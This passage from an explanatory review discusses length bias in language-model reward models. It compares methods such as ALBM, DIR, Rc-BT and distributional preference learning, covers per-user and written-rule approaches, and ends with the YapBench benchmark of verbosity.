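No other group appears to have repeated the WebGPT experiment, but Li, Cheng and colleagues trained ALBM on different data as a baseline for their own method, DIR (*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, 2025). They trained the reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, in which the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). They then used each reward model to train two versions of Llama with reinforcement learning.

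DIR does not take the query into account. A small classifier predicts from the reward model's internal state whether the chosen answer is the longer one, and training removes the information that the classifier uses. In the table, the ordinary reward model is a public one from Skywork, and all figures are percentages. The first two rows are averages over nine tests of subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge.

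| Test of the trained language model | Ordinary | ALBM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.3 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Nine tests, Llama 3 8B SFT | 56.9 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| MT-Bench wins over starting model, Llama 3.1 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 56.9 |
| MT-Bench wins over starting model, Llama 3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 19.7 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval, Llama 3 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

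ALBM did better than the ordinary reward model in four rows and worse in two. Most of the differences are small. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, so its win rates have a standard error of about 4 points. Bu and colleagues' own results on other data and base models are similarly mixed.

DIR beat ALBM in every row without taking the query into account, which is some evidence that a developer can do well without a prompt gate. But the comparison isn't neutral, because Li and colleagues tried seven strengths of correction for their own method and had less reason to tune a rival's. They also measured overall performance, not whether the gate responds to the question. They describe ALBM as a method that penalises the linear correlation between score and length, which describes its quality head but leaves out the gate. Their preference data may not suit ALBM either, because a length head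 trained to follow length is less useful where the chosen answers tend to be shorter.

Bu and colleagues found that the extra heads increase the time the model takes to score an answer by only 0.75%. The increase in training time is larger. Li and colleagues' table gives 78 minutes for ALBM and 50 for an ordinary reward model, although their text gives 68 for ALBM.

Other researchers cite the paper for the problem it describes but do not adopt its solution. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that longer answers can score higher without being correspondingly better. Its own method gives a bonus during reinforcement learning to answers that score above average for their prompt and are shorter than the other above-average answers. The method has no gate and leaves the reward model unchanged. Because it judges length against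 good answers to the same prompt, it does not need to predict anything from the prompt's wording.

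## Other ways to make the weight of length depend on the request

ALBM's prompt gate is one way to let the request set the length weight, and an invented example gives an idea of how much any such design could improve accuracy. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of explanations and factual lookups, and the longer answer wins 70% of the time on explanations and 45% of the time on lookups. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer will always pick the longer one, because it wins more often overall, and will be right 57.5% of the time. A model that ignores length will be right 50% of the time. A model that also receives the query type will pick the longer answer on explanations and the shorter one on lookups, and will be right 70% and 55% of the time, or 62.5% overall.

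The five-point gain over pooling comes entirely from lookups, where the better guess switches from the longer answer to the shorter one. If the longer answer won 54% of lookups instead of 45%, it would be the best guess for every query, and a model would be right 62% of the time with or without the query type. Adding the type would change only the model's confidence, from 62% on both types to 70% on explanations and 54% on lookups. The average training penalty, which depends on confidence, would still fall from 0.664 to 0.650, so a real difference in length weights can exist without affecting accuracy. Search Arena's votes resemble this second case, because longer answers tended to win on lookups too.

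A real reward model also scores content, so the query type can still change some of its rankings. When the longer answer wins 54% of lookups, the correct length bonus on lookups is 0.16, but pooling gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.49 on every query. If the longer answer to a lookup is worse in content by 0.3, the pooled model still ranks it higher, while a model with the correct bonus ranks the shorter one higher.

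### Why a positive weight keeps lengthening answers

Even a correct weight can make answers too long once a language model trains on the scores. A constant positive weight raises the score by the same amount for every extra hundred words, however long the answer already is. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or a hard cap on length, limits how long answers become.

With an ideal length, the score itself provides a stopping point. Suppose the starting model's answers to a lookup average m hundred words with a standard deviation of s, follow a normal distribution, and do not differ in quality by length. By the formula for the best policy under reinforcement learning, a constant weight w raises the average length to

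m + w × s² / β

where β sets the penalty for drift. This grows without limit as β shrinks. If the score instead subtracts c × (L − L\*)², the new average is

(m / s² + 2c × L\* / β) / (1 / s² + 2c / β)

which lies between the old average and the ideal length L\*, and moves closer to L\* as β shrinks. The table starts from answers of 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. It compares a weight of only 0.1 per hundred words with an ideal length of 150 words and c = 0.5, the values used earlier for a pointed question.

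| Drift penalty β | Average length, constant weight | Average length, ideal length of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 words | 164 words |
| 0.02 | 325 words | 154 words |
| 0.01 | 450 words | 152 words |

A model that predicts an ideal length can still predict the wrong one. But if it predicts 300 words for a lookup that needs 150, training won't push the average length past 300, whereas a wrong constant weight on length sets no such limit.

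### What the reward model does not see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) develops a theory of what happens when preference data depend on hidden context, which is any information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater used, or even the day of the week. For length, it would include whether the person asking is in a hurry, already knows the subject, or wants to check the answer.

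They prove that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that an answer beats the others. It ignores how much people care. In their example, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that matters a great deal to the minority.

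The same thing can happen with length. In this invented example, half the people who send a prompt are in a hurry and half are studying the subject. Each person always picks the answer they value more.

| | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to people in a hurry | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Value to people studying | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of comparisons won | 50% | 50% | 50% |

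The medium answer is best on average, but every comparison ends in a tie, so a reward model trained on these choices would give all three answers the same score. An analyst might conclude that length doesn't matter for this prompt, although everyone who sent it cares about length. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. They also show that ordinary training ranks answers correctly if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. Length probably breaks this condition, because a very short or very long answer suits some people much better than others, while a medium one is tolerable to most.

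Their own method, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A chosen) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that the answer's value depends on something the model cannot see. They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of the variation in value that visible features explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without telling the model which was which.

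Nobody seems to have used this method to look for hidden context about length, and it would not always work. In the table of short, medium and long answers, equal means fit the tied votes perfectly for any values of σ, so the votes can't show that the medium answer is safer. Comparisons with clearly worse answers might show this, since even a poor answer of the right length could beat a good answer that was far too long for that person. A developer who learned that people disagree about long answers to a prompt would still have to find out what missing information explains the disagreement.

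### Prompts that reward models barely use

The type of query is not hidden context in this strict sense, because the reward model receives the prompt as input, but the model may make little use of it. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained reward models from six base models on OpenAssistant, a public preference dataset. On average, the reward models agreed with the human choice on 60.1% of test pairs with the right prompt, 61.6% when the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and 60.6% when they swapped in prompts from other pairs. Each model picked the same answer as it had with the right prompt in at least 85% of pairs.

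Always picking the longer answer would have been right on 59.8% of these pairs, so the models did about as well as this simple rule. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 368 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is too large to show that removing the prompt helps, but the result is fairly convincing evidence that removing it hardly hurts. If a reward model's choices barely change when the prompt changes, it probably gives length about the same weight for explanations as for lookups, even though the prompt shows which one the user wants.

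### Inferring the context first

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the judgment into two steps. The system first works out the context, such as who is asking and why, and then scores the answers given that context. They show how errors in the two steps add up. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers. If c is the true context and ĉ the one that the system inferred, then

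error in Δ ≤ | Δ(c) − Δ̂(c) | + | Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) |

where the hat on Δ marks the model's estimates. The first term is the error the model would make with the right context. The second is the difference between its estimates for the right context and the wrong one. Suppose that for someone in a hurry, a long answer is worth 0.5 less than a short one, and the model's estimate is 0.4 less. If it mistakes this person for a student, for whom it values the long answer at 0.7 more, the bound is 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2, and the actual error is also 1.2. Misjudging the context costs nothing when both contexts call for the same answer, and costs most when they call for opposite ones, which is also when inferring the context is most useful.

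The opening example gives an idea of how accurate the inference has to be. If a model misjudges the type of a share e of explanations and the same share of lookups, and always acts on its guess, its accuracy falls from 62.5% to

62.5% − 25% × e

At an error rate of 20%, this is 57.5%, no better than pooling. A model can avoid this loss by weighing both possible types by their probability instead of committing to one. If its probabilities are accurate, it will pick the longer answer whenever it is too unsure of the type, and so never do worse than pooling. This favours letting the length weight vary smoothly with the prompt over assigning each prompt a single label.

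Pitis and colleagues tested whether models can use a context once they have one. They had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts that favoured different answers. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay covers vitamins and history for a student in a nutrition class, but sales for one entering a business competition. Without the context, models could do no better than chance. Given a one-sentence description of what mattered, an ordinary reward model built on Mistral 7B was right 86.7% of the time, and a version trained on such examples was right 98.5% of the time. Given a description of the situation instead, they were right 74.9% and 96.2% of the time. These were easy cases, since people who checked samples of the data agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

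Inferring a context from real data helped much less. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 read the prompt and both answers and wrote a likely context. This raised agreement with the voters by an average of 3.3 percentage points across nine models, but by only 0.9 to 1.7 points for the four that had been most accurate without it. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, the average gain was 10.1 points. That figure overstates how much a context helps, because a description written after seeing the result can reveal it. Still, the models could use a good description, and the difficulty was writing one without seeing the vote.

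A context may also have little effect on a model's ratings. Pitis and colleagues instructed models to rate poor answers higher, but the ratings from the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct still matched the original preferences on 86.5% of one set of pairs. A developer who labels a prompt "factual lookup, keep it short" should therefore check that the label changes the scores.

### Comparing the designs

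The designs below all let length count differently in different situations, but they need different information.

| Design | What it needs | Effect of misjudging the type of request |
|---|---|---|
| A length weight for each category | A correct category label | Too much or too little credit for length, possibly with the wrong sign |
| An explicit length limit | A limit in the prompt | None if the user wrote the limit, but the wrong limit if software guessed it |
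| A length weight for each user | Many ratings or comments from that user | None, because one weight covers all of that user's requests |
| A written rule | A model or rater able to apply it to the request | A brief answer where the user wanted a full one, or the reverse |
| A verbosity setting | A choice by the user or developer | None, because one setting covers every request |

Misjudging the request can't affect three of the designs, at least in their basic form, but two of these, a user weight and a verbosity setting, avoid the problem only because they leave out the type of request. Someone who generally likes long answers may still want only a number when asking for the boiling point of ethanol.

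A developer could take a weight for each category from an analysis of votes. Search Arena's data would give 0.156 for lookups and roughly 0.38 for everything else. Such weights are easy to inspect and correct, unlike the output of a learned gate. If the system misclassified a lookup, its predicted chance that an answer one standard deviation longer would win would rise from 54% to 59%. This error is small, but reinforcement learning would magnify it, as it does any bonus for length. Category weights also treat all lookups alike, although some need more text than others.

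### Training on explicit length limits

Users sometimes state the length they want, and a reward model should score answers accordingly. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward models could not do this. When only one of two suitable answers met a stated limit, the models chose it about half the time.

An obvious approach is to add length limits to the prompts in ordinary preference pairs and mark the answer that meets the limit as better. Reward models trained this way quickly learned to check length but became worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore developed the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Rc-BT compares two prompts for the same answer instead of two answers to the same prompt.

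Suppose a person preferred a 180-word answer about vaccines to a 90-word one. From this pair, Rc-BT makes two new comparisons. The 180-word answer should score higher with the original prompt than with a version that adds a limit of 100 words, because the answer breaks that limit. The 90-word answer should score higher with a version that adds a limit of 120 words than with the original prompt, because it meets that limit. If x₁ is the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ the prompt with the limit that the rejected answer meets, the loss is

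L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and λ balances the two terms. The reward model also trains on the original pairs.

These comparisons score the same answer under different prompts, so anything that depends only on the answer cancels out, including a bonus for its length. In an ordinary comparison, what cancels out is anything that depends only on the prompt. The reward model can therefore reduce the loss only by comparing the answer's length with the limit. Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because when Cai and colleagues trained only on the broken limits, the reward model gave lower scores to any prompt with a limit, even one that the answer met.

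No person made these new judgments, and the second isn't obviously right, because a 120-word limit doesn't make a mediocre 90-word answer any better. The comparison makes more sense as an exercise in noticing length than as a record of what people prefer.

Cai and colleagues measured how well the reward models judged quality on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other. Accuracy averaged 58.0% for the ordinary reward models, 61.6% for ODIN and 71.3% for Rc-BT, which was the most accurate on all six base models. The size of its lead is uncertain because the models may have been tested on different pairs. Ten of the twelve accuracy figures for the ordinary models and ODIN correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 376, but five of the six for Rc-BT correspond to whole numbers out of 312.

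They then used the 7B reward models to train a small Qwen chat model with reinforcement learning, and had a language model compare its answers with those it gave before training. The model trained with Rc-BT won 49.3% of comparisons, against 45.0% with ODIN and 40.3% with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were less than half as long as those from the model trained with the ordinary one. Unless there were many ties, even this model was no better than it had been before training. A version of the method for DPO had the highest win rate on all four models tested, from 44.6% to 64.3%, ahead of R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO.

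Developers can also shorten answers without targeting length directly. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a method meant to keep preferences from becoming skewed over repeated rounds of training. As an unexpected benefit, the method shortened answers more than R-DPO or a length penalty did.

Rc-BT shows that a reward model can learn to make length depend on the prompt, but only when the prompt includes a length limit. "What is the capital of France?" has no limit, though most people would expect a short answer. For prompts like this, Cai and colleagues aim for a score that doesn't change when an answer gets longer but keeps the same meaning, so a padded answer would tie with a brief one. Software could add a limit before scoring, such as 30 words for a lookup, but if it mistook another question for a lookup, it would penalise a good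 answer for being too long.

### Weights for each user

A user's history might reveal the context that a prompt leaves out. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each of those users would. Their trained reward model agreed with these choices 52.8% of the time without a profile and 80.3% with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 earlier choices, agreement was 76.2%, and with only two choices it was 63.7%.

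Personal information improved predictions far less for PRISM's human participants. GPT-4 Turbo was playing a role from a fixed description, so its choices were probably more consistent than a person's. The answers also came from a dataset built so that preferences would reverse with the context, and the profiles covered much more than length. The result suggests that a system might need few examples if people behaved like the profiles, but it doesn't show that people behave that way.

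A profile can also introduce a stereotype. In the data for *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), preferred and rejected answers were about equally long overall, but the preferred answers for AI professors were significantly longer. The paper suggests this may reflect an assumption that professors want as much information as possible. A real professor checking a date between meetings may want a single line. A reward model trained on such data would learn to score longer answers higher for professors, whether or not professors prefer them.

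### Written rules and settings

Developers also give written guidance on how long answers should be. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the first version of a public document on how the company's models should behave. One default was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Another was to support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use, which affects length because a program that requests a command may fail if the reply includes an explanation, whereas a person might welcome one.

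The rule on length is clear when the user has stated a limit. Otherwise "thorough" and "efficient" can conflict, and the rule doesn't specify which takes priority. For the garlic question, "allicin" is an efficient answer and a paragraph about pain receptors is a thorough one. A rule like this leaves the decision to whoever applies it, which allows for requests that fit no category but makes the outcome harder to predict.

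A written rule also has no effect until a developer trains or instructs a model to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later version, outlines intended behavior. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it uses the document as a target for training and evaluation, and that the document is not a claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. If training still relies on a reward model that favours length, the rule and the reward will conflict.

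Some models instead have a verbosity control, which lets a user or developer choose how much the model writes. This avoids having to infer a taste for brevity from ratings. But a setting chosen for quick lookups will also shorten an explanation of how vaccines work, unless the person changes it between requests. The setting acts like a uniform length weight chosen by the person using the model.

Models don't always follow instructions about length. Cai and colleagues say that current models can respond to words like "concise" but struggle with numerical limits such as "150 words or less". *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary in about half its answers on some tasks, even though the prompts asked for concise answers.

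### How much models write when a short answer would do

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces YapBench, a benchmark whose first version dates from January 2026. It measures how much models write in response to 304 prompts for which its designers consider a short answer sufficient. Sixty are empty or ambiguous messages, such as "help" or "42", where the model should acknowledge the message or ask what the user means. Another 126 are factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a command. For each prompt, the designers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, such as "George Orwell", as a baseline. The score is the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds the baseline, or zero if it is no longer.

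They tested 76 models, counting a model twice when they ran it both with and without a reasoning mode. For each model, they took the median excess in each category. The table gives the lowest and highest of these medians, and the middle value, calculated from the full results.

| Type of prompt | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or ambiguous | 18 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 190 | 1,200 (GLM-4.5) |
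| Factual question | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 127 | 1,126 (Qwen-Plus, reasoning) |
| One line of code | 1.5 (Grok 4 Fast) | 461 | 2,096 (GLM-4.5) |

A typical model added 127 characters to a factual answer. That is about 20 words, or one extra sentence, which many readers would hardly notice. On coding prompts, it typically added closer to 75 words, often to explain a command that the user had asked for by describing it.

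Models' answers already varied in length with the type of request, but not in the same way for every model. GPT-5 came closest to the baseline on factual questions but added a median of 272.5 characters on ambiguous messages, while Grok 4.1 Fast added 27 characters on ambiguous messages, 4 on code and 263 on factual questions. In the benchmark, newer models also had a mild tendency to be wordier, but the correlation of 0.21 across 57 models could easily be chance (p is about 0.12).

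The designers set the baselines by internal review, not by users' votes, and rewrote or removed a prompt when reviewers kept disagreeing about its minimal answer. The review was meant to find the shortest sufficient answer, which isn't necessarily the one people like best. The students in Lin and colleagues' study mostly wanted more than that even for a simple fact, while the judges in Kaisser and colleagues' study preferred a phrase. The baselines are also strict. "The capital of France is Paris." would count as 26 characters too long, and in one worked example "0°C" has an excess of 3 because the baseline is "0".

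The benchmark can't measure whether a model adapts its length to the request, because every prompt calls for a short answer and no answer loses points for being too short. A model that replied to everything in three words would score extremely well. The designers plan to add prompts where detail helps, such as requests for step-by-step instructions, so that the benchmark doesn't reward answers that are too brief.
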